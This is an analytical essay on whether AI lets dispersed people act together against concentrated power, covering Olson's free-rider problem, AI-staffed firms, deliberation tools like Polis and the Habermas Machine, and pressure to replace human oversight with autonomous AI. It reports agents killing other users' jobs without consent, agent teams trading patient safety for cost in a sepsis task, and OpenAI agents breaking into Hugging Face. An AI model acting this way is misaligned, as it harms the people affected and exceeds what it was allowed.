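A resident who writes as well as a property developer still has little influence alone, so residents must act together to resist a development. The earlier example of one large actor against 90 people showed that combining can reverse the odds when contests are decisive. But this requires people who would gain from combining to do so, and the economist Mancur Olson argued that they usually won't.

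Olson (1965) claims in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily act to achieve their common goals, even when they all agree on the goals and how to reach them. His encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all benefit from a tariff on imports. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not they paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and one farmer's dues almost certainly won't decide whether it passes. So each farmer does best by free-riding, which means letting others pay.

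The problem gets worse as groups grow. Suppose an hour of campaigning brings a group of a million people $1,000 in benefits. The campaigner's share is a tenth of a cent. An AI agent that did the same work for one cent would still cost its user ten times what they got back.

Olson describes two ways to get members of a group to contribute. In a small group, members can do so voluntarily, because each gets a large share of the benefit and notices when someone else stops contributing. A large group needs "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and some farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay their members. Governments make taxes compulsory for the same reason.

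Established groups have more of these incentives. Doctors organised before labourers, and unemployed people have no workplace to picket. Olson concludes that collective action overall tends to favour people who are already well placed.

His theory is about self-interest, and he thought it was of little use for studying religious or philanthropic groups. Many people join protests because they care about the cause, and making it much easier to take part could matter a great deal to them. But they may face an AI-staffed organisation that can act without relying on anyone's commitment to a cause.

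### What copies have that colleagues lack

In an AI-staffed organisation, AI systems do most of the work that employees used to do. The owner pays for computing power and assigns the tasks, and doesn't have to persuade the workers to contribute. Ordinary companies also overcome free-riding, through wages and supervision, but this gets harder as they grow.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes several limits on how well people work together in a company. People can pay attention to only so many colleagues. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so some of it is lost whenever one person hands work to another. They may also put their own careers ahead of the company's goals.

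Copies of a single model might avoid much of this. They start with the same knowledge and can pursue the same objective. One copy can pass another its entire working state, such as a large program or a half-finished calculation, instead of a summary. When one copy finds a method that works, the rest can adopt it immediately. A company that wants a thousand good negotiators would normally have to find and train a thousand people, but it could run a thousand copies of a good AI negotiator for the price of the computing. It would also need fewer supervisors if the copies had no private interests to pursue. (The owner would also lose the employees who might have refused an order, which is a danger in its own right.)

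### How large could an AI-staffed organisation grow?

Imas and colleagues build an economic model around the difference between competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, and coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75n/(1+n)) × (1+n)^(c−1)

Here L is the firm's competence, n is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off quickly. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because each person has more colleagues to coordinate with.

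The most productive firm size depends on coordination, c, but not on L, because doubling L doubles output at every size. That size is 1.75/(1−c) − 1, which gives 6 workers when c is 0.75, the value used for most people in the example, and 34 when c is 0.95. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. The paper calls AI with c above 1 "supercooperative".

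The table uses the formula to give output per worker, with competence set to 1 throughout.

| Workers in the firm | Coordination 0.75 | Coordination 0.95 | Coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 9.1 |

Ten thousand people in firms of six would produce about 28,000 units. Ten thousand supercooperative copies in one firm would produce about 91,000, although no copy is more competent than any of the people. This matters for the diffusion reply because augmentation mainly raises each person's competence and may not help a thousand people work together as one organisation.

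In the model, people benefit from having different skills. A coder who writes badly and a writer who codes badly each have a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. Groups of people with complementary skills can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person. But this advantage is fixed in size, while a supercooperative firm's advantage grows with the market it serves.

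In Imas and colleagues' model, any firm can rent as many copies of the same AI as it likes at the same price. Access is about as equal as it can be, but production can still become concentrated. They prove that in a very large market, every firm's share shrinks towards zero if AI-only firms have diminishing returns to size, but almost all production ends up in giant firms if the AI is supercooperative.

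The model also assumes that markets are competitive, firms only break even, and an outsider can always propose a better arrangement to replace the whole industry. These assumptions make its giant firm less threatening than a real company that supplied an entire market, which would be harder to dislodge and could use its position for political ends that the model leaves out. The model also treats coordination as a single number without explaining where it comes from, and the paper presents its results as scenarios, not forecasts.

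Firm size can both fall and rise as AI improves. More competent AI can make firms smaller at first, because a few managers can do more with it. Once coordination passes the threshold, firms become enormous. After that they need fewer and fewer agents, because customer demand is limited. Imas and colleagues expect that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity will stop a single firm from taking over everything. Some small markets in the model keep their human firms throughout.

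Present AI seems to be well below the threshold. The paper cites estimates by Ord that an AI team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team therefore raises its output by 39% to 60%, whereas doubling a supercooperative team would more than double its output. The estimates ignore how much faster a team finishes, which is often the reason for using one. Large teams have also produced remarkable results, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An organisation can always set its copies to work on separate jobs, where poor teamwork doesn't reduce their output.

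### When everyone sends their own agent

If people's own agents could coordinate well, separate users might not need to form a single organisation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with up to five models in 77 scenarios where users wanted different things from a shared resource that could not satisfy them all. In one version, each user had an agent, and the agents could message one another. In the other, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone.

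The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The percentages measure how close the group came to the best possible outcome. In the clinic, they measure how often the group booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient whose appointment had to move.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not in the largest teams |
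| Queue of software changes before a release | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| Group meal order or booking | About half as likely as the coordinator to honour one user's special request | | 79% of failed attempts succeed when repeated, compared with 46% without the remedy |

The other models also did worse with separate agents. In the computing task, participation fell sharply as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. This probably has a different cause from Olson's problem, though it looks similar. His farmers stay out because they will get the tariff anyway, while an agent that never acts doesn't obviously gain anything for its user.

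GPT and Qwen agents killed or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. With nobody in charge of priorities, an agent could improve the total score by interfering with other users' jobs, even though the researchers whose jobs it killed were worse off.

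Communication didn't reliably help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message one another, because they could still read shared patient notes. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message often arrived after that agent had acted.

The remedies were fairly simple. In the clinic, agents needed clearer instructions, for example to book the patient before ending the call. For group orders, most of the improvement came from blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues got the best results by adding a team lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to put the most valuable work first.

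These results suggest that separate users need good shared procedures more than smarter agents. But the experimenters could impose a procedure or appoint a lead. People who don't trust one another have to agree on one, and whoever controls it gains some power over the rest. The groups were also small, with 4 to 16 agents in most settings and at most 52 in the clinic. None faced an opponent, so the experiments measured how much separate agents lose by coordinating badly, not how well they would do against one.

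### Teams of copies fail too

A single organisation can also coordinate badly, even when all its agents share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, one managing the project and eight writing code.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so the task tested which one they would sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with two weaker models the gap was five points or less.

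The main reason seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on that task.

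Asking the copies to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a lead agent that had authority to change any part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models.

Having identical agents can also be a handicap. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents had to choose between two resources without seeing one another's choices. When they all learned that an earlier agent had succeeded with the first, all nine chose it in every one of 24 runs. They completed six jobs and left the second resource idle, when splitting up would have completed eight.

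Copies of an AI can coordinate on a large scale while ignoring the task their owner gave them, so an AI-staffed organisation is not one mind controlling thousands of workers. In an extreme case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Imas and colleagues report that about 700 took part.

But these weaknesses may not protect opponents of such an organisation. In the sepsis task, catching fewer cases meant spending less money. The teams neglected safety while improving on the business goal, so an owner who cared only about winning might see nothing to fix. The remedies also suit a central owner, who can appoint a lead or send each copy to a different resource with one instruction.

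### Could personal agents bargain their way into a coalition?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because making deals between separate people involves transaction costs, the effort of finding partners, negotiating and making sure that everyone keeps their word. If AI reduced this effort between strangers faster than it reduced the effort of coordinating inside a firm, separate users might catch up with large organisations.

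*The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 book chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents could make it much cheaper for strangers to do business. An agent can contact hundreds of possible partners at once, keep negotiating for months and check afterwards that the other side has delivered. It can also make better matching methods practical. Some methods for assigning workers to jobs work well only if everybody ranks a huge number of options. Few people would do this, but an agent could produce a ranking from a description of what its user wants.

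Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, takes the idea further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity. In Krier's hypothetical example, a factory proposes to pollute more, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly. The coalition names a price for accepting the extra pollution, and the factory must either pay it or drop the proposal. Krier writes that such agents "solve the collective action problem instantly" and create a kind of digital union to offset concentrated wealth.

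Others have begun to work on such tools. Forethought argues that near-term AI could help groups find deals that benefit everyone and hold one another to account. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for the British government agency ARIA, aimed at agents that mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

Easier bargaining would solve some problems. Tenants who have never met could discover that they have the same complaint about a shared landlord. Hundreds of small shops could negotiate a bulk discount that none could get alone. In these cases, everyone involved would gain from a deal, and the main obstacle is arranging it.

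Whether easier bargaining also ends free-riding depends on who has to pay. Suppose the pollution would cost each of the 10,000 residents $100, or $1 million in total, and would earn the factory $600,000. If the residents have a legal right to clean air, the factory would lose money by paying for their consent. The residents don't have to contribute anything, so none of them can free-ride on the others.

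If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents must raise at least $600,000 to stop it, or $60 each. Every resident will breathe the cleaner air whether or not they pay, so the group again faces the full free-rider problem Olson described, even if bargaining takes no time or money.

Agents could help by making conditional promises, which would be tedious to collect by hand. Each resident could agree to pay $60 only if all the others do. Any refusal would then end the deal, so signing is worth $40 to everyone. But one person who refuses, or who never set up an agent, can block it. If the deal needs only 9,000 signatures, at about $67 each, it can go ahead despite some refusals, but every resident would rather be among the 1,000 who don't pay.

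Krier recognises that people may hold out for more money. He suggests that when a developer wants to buy out a neighbourhood, the homeowners could form a club in which each privately states the lowest price they would accept. Software would then make the developer a single offer with the same price for every owner, so nobody would gain by exaggerating. This is true only if no single owner's number can change the price. If every owner has to agree, the most reluctant one sets it. To discourage chronic exaggeration, Krier proposes taxing people on the value they claim, which would require an authority able to collect the tax.

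Selective incentives may be the more promising route. If AI agents can easily check who has contributed, a consumer group could give discounts only to members who joined its boycott, much as farm cooperatives deduct dues from rebates. Groups that have never had such incentives might then get them. But easier bargaining also helps five large companies fix prices, and small groups like that were already the easiest to organise.

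A coalition of AI agents has weaknesses that an in-person meeting doesn't. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents make it easier for one person to pose as many. A factory could fill the residents' coalition with fake neighbours who accept a low price, unless the coalition can verify its members are real. A platform may also steer the agents it supplies towards its own interests, so workers would be unwise to organise through an agent their employer provides. Krier proposes public vouchers to guarantee everyone a basic agent. These would help people take part, but a richer side could still buy better agents.

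### Deals that the stronger side can break

A bargain also has to last after both sides sign it. The residents can sue a factory that breaks its promise, or insist that it deposit money with a neutral party in advance, and agents could manage thousands of such deposits automatically. Krier accepts that all this relies on a state to enforce contracts, and that bargaining can't stop someone who wants to release a pathogen. When the opponent is a private company and the state works properly, dispersed people don't have to overcome free-riding by themselves, because a government can tax everyone to pay for regulators and courts.

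None of this works against an opponent that controls the state. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no outside authority can hold them to a contract. A ruler might offer the opposition fair elections in exchange for ending a general strike, then cancel the elections once people are back at work. A deposit wouldn't protect the opposition if the ruler also controlled the bank holding it.

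Krier responds that agents would leave a public record of who had agreed to what, and that automated audits would make corruption easier to detect. This would make breaking a promise more politically damaging, and might be enough to restrain a government that expects to face voters or judges. To restrain a government that no longer fears either, many people would have to act at once, at some risk to themselves. Each of them would still do better to stay at home and let the others take the risk, even if AI-assisted deliberation had helped them agree on what to do.

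## Can AI-assisted deliberation help the public act together?

People who can't agree on what they want can't act together, even if none of them is tempted to leave the work to others. To turn private opinions into power, people have to form a view, find something that enough of them agree on, commit to acting on it, and prevail over whoever refuses to go along. AI has made finding agreement much easier. But committing and prevailing matter more for the power concentration objection, because a would-be ruler can tolerate a public that agrees and does nothing.

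Giving everyone a personal assistant may not help with any of these steps. Brandtzaeg warns of "AI individualism", in which people ask a chatbot the questions they once asked neighbours, colleagues and friends of friends. Those are also the people who tell a worker that others are thinking of striking. Deliberation tools, by contrast, are designed for groups.

### How Polis maps opinions

In Polis, an open-source program, an organiser poses a question. People answer with short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike, then picks out the statements that divide the groups and the ones that every group supports.

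Polis can give a different answer from a poll. Suppose 700 drivers and 300 cyclists vote on two proposals for their town. Widening the main road gets support from 95% of drivers and 10% of cyclists, or about 70% overall. Repairing the crossings gets 65% of each group. A poll would put the road first, while Polis would highlight the crossings.

In Taiwan, volunteers and officials made Polis part of a consultation process called vTaiwan, which they used in 2015 to discuss Uber. Participants split into one group that favoured the company and another that didn't, but both agreed on basics such as safety and insurance. The government adopted new rules the following year.

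*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools like Polis use votes on separate statements and may miss the reasoning behind them. Their opinion maps will place two people side by side for rejecting the same proposal, even if their reasons are opposite.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a compromise

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works with people's reasons as well as their votes. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The machine tries to write a statement that a whole group will endorse:

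1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A ranked-choice count of these predicted votes picks a winner, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
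5. Members criticise the winning statement in writing, and the machine drafts and selects again with their criticisms in hand.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. It ran on Chinchilla, a model now many generations old. In 75 of the groups, a randomly chosen participant also served as a mediator, after being trained and promised a bonus for winning statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the amateur mediator's 56% of the time, a narrow margin that reflects first drafts only. The machine was much faster, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

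The study also found that groups became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge at all.

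Members seem to have converged more because of the mediation itself than because an AI provided it. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 formed a demographically representative "virtual citizens' assembly" that met for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement also rose in this group. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison grew from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one didn't hear expert testimony.

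The method has not yet been shown to work for a whole public. The experiments used groups of no more than five people, though a modern model could read a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the effort required of participants, because however much the mediator can read, each person still has to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people who were absent when their representatives compromised may feel little obligation to act on the result.

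### Cooperating without merging

People who merge permanently to resist a stronger opponent risk creating another dominant organisation. In *Plurality* (2024), the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose technology for collaborating across social differences without erasing them. They see society as overlapping groups, in which a nurse may also be a tenant, a Catholic and a union member. The drivers and cyclists could campaign together for better crossings while still disagreeing about the road.

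In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026) similarly advises New York City to use AI to connect residents with the workers who can solve their problems, not to replace those workers.

An alliance of this kind is hard for a leader to capture because it has no standing organisation. It is also easy to split, since an opponent can give the cyclists their crossings and leave the drivers with nothing. A bigger problem is that people who seize power usually have supporters. If one of the groups on a Polis map backs the would-be ruler, no statement against the ruler will win support in every group, and the software will list the question as divisive.

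### What governments did with the results

The largest American exercise of this kind was held in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. According to PBS, nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's residents, took part over 33 days. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. Participants cast roughly 125 votes each on average, so the map of opinion is based on only about 3% of the possible votes. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics.

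Volunteers in eight groups combined these results with their own proposals, and a consultancy condensed the groups' reports into nine priorities. The county's governing body received the plan in April 2026. The plan includes universal childcare and a larger convention centre, but its first priority is to tell the area's story with "oneness". It leaves measurable targets to later five-year cycles, and someone who voted in 2025 would struggle to tell whether the vote had changed anything.

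California has gone further in making such exercises a routine part of government. Its programme, Engaged California, has run three since March 2025.

| Topic | Who took part | What they produced | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Over 900 people affected by the fires | An action plan with five top needs | Published next steps with local governments and utilities |
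| Government efficiency, 2025 | About 1,450 state employees | About 2,600 ideas | Began acting on some of them |
| AI policy, 2026 | About 2,700 residents | Three priorities, including accountability for AI companies that cause harm | Promised that the results would help guide policy |

The fire deliberation is the likeliest to have changed what a government did. The programme's director and one of its designers wrote in the Miami Herald that the plan was "visibly shaping decisions", for example on burying power lines and speeding up permits. Government Technology reports that the next steps also include better water systems for firefighting and $3 billion in federal assistance and loans. A state would probably want most of these after any such fire, so it is hard to know how much the participants added.

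Participation in the other two was low. All 247,000 state workers could use the tool, according to QOSHE's *Good news* (2026), but only about 0.6% did. The deliberation about AI was open to everyone in the state, but fewer than one Californian in 10,000 joined. Its participants called for strong rules, but *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) presents their recommendations as an addition to the governor's existing framework of laws.

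Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, finds that over more than three decades of public deliberation, excellent processes have often produced thoughtful recommendations that had no effect on policy, while more modest processes have sometimes influenced it. Better software for finding agreement does not solve this problem by itself.

A law signed in September 2026 may help a little. It makes Engaged California permanent from January 2027 if the legislature funds it (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). No agency has to adopt a recommendation, but the state must report every year on whether it implemented earlier recommendations and whether they improved the problem, so officials will have to record when they ignore the public. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) would go further and use some deliberations as the basis for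 legislation, with that role clear from the start. Weinberg is a scholar at Carnegie California, which helps to develop the programme.

### Who sets the question and the rules

Whoever runs a mediator can steer the result by choosing the rule for selecting a statement, even if the statements themselves are unbiased. Suppose five people are choosing between two statements. Four rate the first 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate the second 6. A rule that picks the highest average chooses the first statement (7.4 against 6), but a rule that protects the least satisfied member chooses the second. Tessler and colleagues discuss both kinds of rule, and each has a respectable philosophical defence, so an operator could pick whichever gave the result they preferred and call it fair.

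The operator also chooses the question. The Democracy Column, written by an adviser to Engaged California, reports that the first topic was going to be social media rules for young people, until the state switched to the fires a few weeks before the launch. The state had a good reason to switch, but the decision was still its own. The new law bars outside organisations that fund the programme from selecting topics or taking part, but it doesn't stop the government from avoiding questions about itself.

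The operator of a deliberation can also influence it through summaries. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that condensing thousands of comments always determines which views disappear. It proposes letting people trace a summary back to what participants wrote and contest how it represents them.

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that a human chair has all these powers too and is harder to inspect. An operator can publish the Habermas Machine's counting rule, and participants in the experiments ranked the drafts themselves. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved. They also found that people in the minority, who made up 29% of members on average, got a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

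The developers ran those tests on a mediator they meant to be fair, so the tests show little about one built to mislead. It would be safer if rival organisations ran their own mediators on the same opinions and let participants vote on the results. This is especially important because Google built both the Habermas Machine and Sensemaker, and the public may one day want to use such tools to deliberate about Google.

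*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. When the public faces a more powerful opponent, a mediator that searches for wording everybody can accept may also settle on a demand so mild that the opponent can grant it without giving anything up.

### Who turns up

Adding participants doesn't correct a biased sample. If 40% of a town supports a plan and supporters are twice as likely to take part, about 57% of participants will support it, whether there are 80 of them or 8,000. Bowling Green's website was open to anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county, and Engaged California also relies on people to opt in. Weinberg reports that Engaged California's fire pilot had only reasonable success in reaching a diverse group and couldn't pay people for their time.

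Random selection is the best remedy. *We the People*, a national successor to the Bowling Green exercise, recruited about 2,500 Americans, five from each congressional district. In PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen says his team chose people at random and made the national sample representative by age, race, party, education and other traits. A truly random sample of that size would usually come within two percentage points of the public's view.

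But a sample can show accurately what the public thinks and still be too small to help the public act. Five people in a congressional district can't organise a boycott there. The 8,000 in Bowling Green were less representative, but they made up a tenth of the city, which is enough to worry any candidate in a local election. To get both representativeness and numbers, the public would have to let a random group work out a proposal and then win everyone else's support through ordinary campaigning.

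### Persuasion and fake participants

AI can corrupt a deliberation before it starts by changing what people believe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk to chatbots about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a group arrives misinformed, the statement it gets may be well written but repeat the group's errors. Citizens' assemblies address this with expert witnesses and balanced briefing papers, and Weinberg notes that AI has made such materials cheaper to translate and adapt.

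Fake participants are a more direct threat. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated answers.

Polis offers some protection against crude attacks, because a thousand fake accounts that all vote the same way mostly enlarge one group, and a statement still needs support from the other groups. A more careful attacker can block agreement with fewer accounts. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, and 80% of each group supports a proposal. If 300 fake accounts copy the first group's votes on everything else but reject the proposal, its support in that group falls to 50%. Faking agreement is harder, since raising a proposal's support from 30% to 60% in both groups would take 750 fake accounts, but someone trying to dominate a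 divided public usually only needs to keep it divided.

Inviting randomly selected people and confirming their identities keeps out nearly all fake participants, though real participants can still have a chatbot write their answers. This process also gives the organiser a record of who said what. The record is harmless when the discussion is about parks, but dangerous when the government is the organiser and participants want to criticise it.

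### From agreement to power

The experiments and trials mostly cover the first two steps. The Habermas Machine changed some views and produced statements that people endorsed, but endorsing a statement requires no sacrifice, and participants weren't asked to pay dues, join a strike or switch banks. The machine may even make commitment harder, because each person uses it privately. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants therefore lose the chance to build relationships, and people are more likely to take a risk alongside others they have met.

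Opinion maps could help people commit to acting together when they hold back only because they don't know how many others agree. Suppose 10,000 people would each join a protest if they expected at least 3,000 others to come, but nobody goes because each thinks hardly anyone agrees with them. A trustworthy map showing that 7,000 of them feel strongly could change that. But if people would rather let others do the work, the map may encourage them to stay home by showing that the cause already has plenty of support.

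Taiwan's dispute with Uber reached the fourth step. Agreement on Polis didn't make the company comply with the new rules. The public prevailed because the state took its side and could fine Uber until it gave way. The legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed services, Uber suspended its operations in Taiwan in February 2017, and two months later it returned with cars from licensed rental companies.

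Bowling Green's exercise, Engaged California and vTaiwan all had the cooperation of the authority that received the results. A government that feared the results could refuse to take part, but people can organise without its permission because anyone can download and run Polis. According to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software, a local newspaper helped bring 2,000 residents into an earlier Bowling Green exercise in 2018, and the residents then used the results to press their officials to act.

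Officials who need votes have reason to respond to that kind of pressure. If a ruler has stopped holding fair elections, a public that agrees would have to fall back on refusing to work, pay or obey. Refusing hurts the ruler only if the ruler still needs the people who refuse.

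## What happens if one actor replaces its people with autonomous AI?

An actor that can run an army, a ministry or a company on autonomous AI doesn't need people who might refuse orders, and it may also move faster than rivals who wait for people to decide. Both advantages come from replacing people rather than augmenting them, so giving everyone else better tools doesn't remove either one.

### How much people slow things down

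Suppose a company takes 100 days to design a product, and people need ten of those days for decisions that the company won't leave to AI. If AI did everything else instantly, the design would still take ten days. In general, if a share h of the work must stay human and people don't get any faster, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/h. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does the rest of the work s times as fast as people did, the speed-up is

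1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Speed of AI compared with people | Half the work stays human | 10% stays human | 1% stays human | None stays human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When AI is ten times as fast as people, an organisation that leaves 10% of its work to people is about half as fast as one that uses only AI. When AI is 1,000 times as fast, the organisation with people is only about a hundredth as fast as the other. Keeping people therefore puts an organisation further behind as AI improves, even though the people work as well as before.

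The limit applies to steps that have to happen one after another. A court with a backlog can hire more judges and decide more cases a year, but each judge still needs the same time to read a file. An organisation can also have people check only a sample of decisions, but then AI makes the rest by itself.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern applies Amdahl's law to firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the firm's speed. Gwern concludes that autonomous AI will tend to displace AI that only advises people.

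People have come to matter less in the human-computer chess teams that Vinge proposed in 1993. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Chess is much easier to hand over to AI than the work of a government ministry, though, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

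Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than advisers, because an AI that can act can choose what data to collect and what to try next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by studying human games, but it needed to play against itself to become superhuman. Besides, an agent should never do worse than an adviser, since it can always choose not to act.

That last argument is flawed. A human supervisor can also choose never to intervene, so the same logic implies that a supervised agent should never do worse than an unsupervised one. In practice, supervisors take time and sometimes intervene when they shouldn't, while agents sometimes take actions they shouldn't, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Which mistake does more harm depends on the job. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters, such as the hacking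 of a whole drone fleet, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

### When replacing people pays

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides whether to augment its people or automate their work. Automating doubles a side's effective effort, but accidents and poor judgement reduce its payoff by 20. The ratio-form contest function gives each side's expected payoff, after this reduction, for two levels of decisiveness (m).

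| A side's choice | m = 1, rival augments | m = 1, rival automates | m = 3, rival augments | m = 3, rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | 50 | 33 | 50 | 11 |
| Automate | 47 | 30 | 69 | 30 |

Whatever its rival does, each side does better by augmenting when m is 1 and by automating when m is 3. So when m is 3, both sides automate and get 30 each, though they would have got 50 each if both had augmented. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a side with no wish to dominate may automate, for fear of getting only 11 if it augments and its rival doesn't.

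In this game, automating is the better choice whatever the other side does, as long as it costs less than 100 × (p − 0.5), where p is the chance that a side wins if it alone automates. That threshold is about 17 when m is 1 and 39 when m is 3. It is therefore hardest to keep people in contests where small advantages matter most, such as high-speed trading and some kinds of combat.

Automating becomes more tempting if somebody else suffers part of the harm, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Suppose a side that automates suffers only 10 of the 20, and its rival suffers the other 10. Each side then does better by automating, even when m is 1. It gets 57 instead of 50 if its rival augments, and 30 instead of 23 if its rival automates. Both sides therefore automate, and each again ends up with 30.

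Penalties can also change the answer. Suppose m is 3, a side bears the full 20 for its own accidents, and other countries or customers impose a penalty of 25 on any side that automates alone. Automating alone now brings 44, so two rivals who are both augmenting have no reason to switch. But a side that expects its rival to automate should still automate too, because that brings 30 rather than 11. Either arrangement can last, and whether the rivals trust each other determines which one they settle into. The penalty must also be likely, because a side that expects to escape it more than about a quarter of the time gains by switching.

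### Can everyone else copy the strategy?

If one actor automates successfully, the others might keep their share of power by doing the same. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) proposes a general version of this idea as something to assume for the sake of argument. For any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources would have an analogous strategy that gained them about as much "flexible influence", which they could use for whatever they turned out to want. The name comes from proofs that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

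If the assumption holds, people who control 90% of the world's resources can keep about 90%. If a defector with the other 10% finds a way to double its resources every month, the majority can use the same method and stay nine times as large. But they have to copy it quickly. If their resources don't grow for two months before they copy it, their share falls to 69%. After four months, it falls to 36%, and even if they then copy the method perfectly, their share stays at 36%.

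Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes would do worse than one that pursues its own goals. Christiano replied that he meant broader instructions than users' immediate wishes. For example, a user might tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, without having to follow every step.

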